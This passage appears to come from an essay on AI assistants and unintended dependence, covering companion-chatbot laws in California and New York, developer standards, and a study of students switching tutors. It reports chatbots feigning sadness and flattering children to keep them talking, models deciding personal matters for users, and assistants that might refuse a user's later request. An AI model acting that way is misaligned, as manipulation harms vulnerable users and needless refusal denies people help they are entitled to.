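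California's SB 243 has applied since 1 January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, when a company knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours during a continuing conversation that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The break reminder isn't required for adults, or for children whose age the company doesn't know.

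New York's first companion law, in force since November 2025, covers users of all ages. It also requires a notice at least every three hours, but only as a reminder that the chatbot is not human. Users who already know this and wish they used the chatbot less would learn nothing from it.

Three hours is also a long time. In the trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, people used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day on average. Some people talk to companion chatbots for far longer, but a rule that starts at three hours will apply only to the most extreme sessions.

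Both states have since gone further for children. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that California passed a set of laws in September 2026 that includes limits on children's chatbot sessions. New York's governor signed a second law on 28 October, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that it bans a dozen companion chatbot features for users under 18 and lets the state's attorney general sue companies that break it.

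Unlike a reminder, New York's new law addresses what might make a child keep talking. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) lists simulated emotions and flattery among the restricted features. The bill's sponsor had described chatbots that act sad when a child tries to leave. A child who stays out of guilt talks longer than she meant to, so banning such behaviour could narrow the gap. But the law is meant to protect children from harm, and it applies regardless of how long they want to talk.

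Brinsa argues that the law's definition of a companion chatbot is broad enough to include general-purpose assistants. If he is right, the law could affect far more people than the word "companion" suggests. He also writes that companies will have to treat every user as a child until they establish that the user is an adult.

### What developers say they want

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published standards that bear on unintended dependence. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and colleagues accept reliance that people would endorse on reflection. They want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom people return to because the friendship is good for them and not out of compulsion. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, they want Claude to provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of help.

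OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) makes human agency one of five values for the company's models, but the foundation is faithfulness to human intent. Models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of it.

This rule is sensible for most requests, but it is hardest to apply to unintended dependence. On Monday the analyst says she wants to write her own thank-you notes, and on Thursday she asks the assistant for one. Both are instructions, and the second may mean that she has changed her mind or that she is tired and will regret it. If the assistant always follows her latest instruction, it will never help her keep to a plan, but if it always follows the earlier one, it will sometimes refuse her for no good reason. A reminder that she can dismiss fits both companies' standards better than a refusal.

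Models may not behave as the standards prescribe. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, gave oracular responses more often than the other models they compared. OpenAI had said in its August 2025 announcement that ChatGPT should help people think through major personal decisions, such as whether to leave a partner, and not decide for them. Neither company's standard includes a figure that outsiders could use to check whether people rely on its models more than they want to.

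### Objections

Critics can reasonably question a company's right to make its product less convenient for adults who like it as it is. This charge of paternalism largely doesn't apply to designs that people choose for themselves, because those designs hold people only to their own plans. It applies more strongly to friction that users can't turn off, and to a model that tells someone to think harder about her marriage on the basis of a single message.

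Leaving everything to users' choice also has a drawback, because people who don't realise how much they use AI won't look for a setting that limits it. A company could ask every new user how directly they want the assistant to answer, and ask again after a month. This would reach people who never open the settings, without assuming that they want less help.

Some designs reduce productivity more than others. Think Multiplier doubled the time people needed to write a paragraph, which would be hard to justify for routine emails. A reminder that appears only when someone departs from her own plan takes a few seconds. Students who learn more from hints may get the time back later, but the analyst gains little from struggling with a form she will fill in once.

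#### Switching to another assistant

People can also stop using an assistant. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned each of 132 programming students one of four AI assistants. Two explained things briefly without writing the full solution, and two replied only with questions. Only one of each kind could see the problem and the student's code.

Of all the students, 15% said they had also used another chatbot. The share was highest (seven of 30, or 23%) among those whose assistant could see their code but only asked questions, though the difference could be due to chance. Most of the students who used another chatbot said the assigned one's guidance was inadequate, and one called the assistant "super rigid". The analysis left out students who never used the assigned chatbot, so it may understate how many people go straight to another.

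The students complained mainly about poor help, which suggests a partial remedy. Students may keep using a tutor that withholds the answer if it still helps them make progress.

#### Commercial incentives

A company that earns money from advertising or charges for each request loses revenue when people use its assistant less. With a flat monthly fee, the incentive is less clear. The company pays for the computing power each request uses, so it saves money when a subscriber sends fewer requests, but a subscriber who hardly uses the assistant may cancel.

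A company that wants to help people use AI less risks losing users to competitors. A columnist in Jewish World Review notes that OpenAI doesn't have to add Estonia's changes to the version of ChatGPT for schools that it sells elsewhere, and that students might switch to another model if the tutor became too demanding. A rule that applied to every company would remove some of that risk. The reminder requirements in California and New York do this for companion chatbots, but they don't require companies to find out how much their users want to rely on AI.
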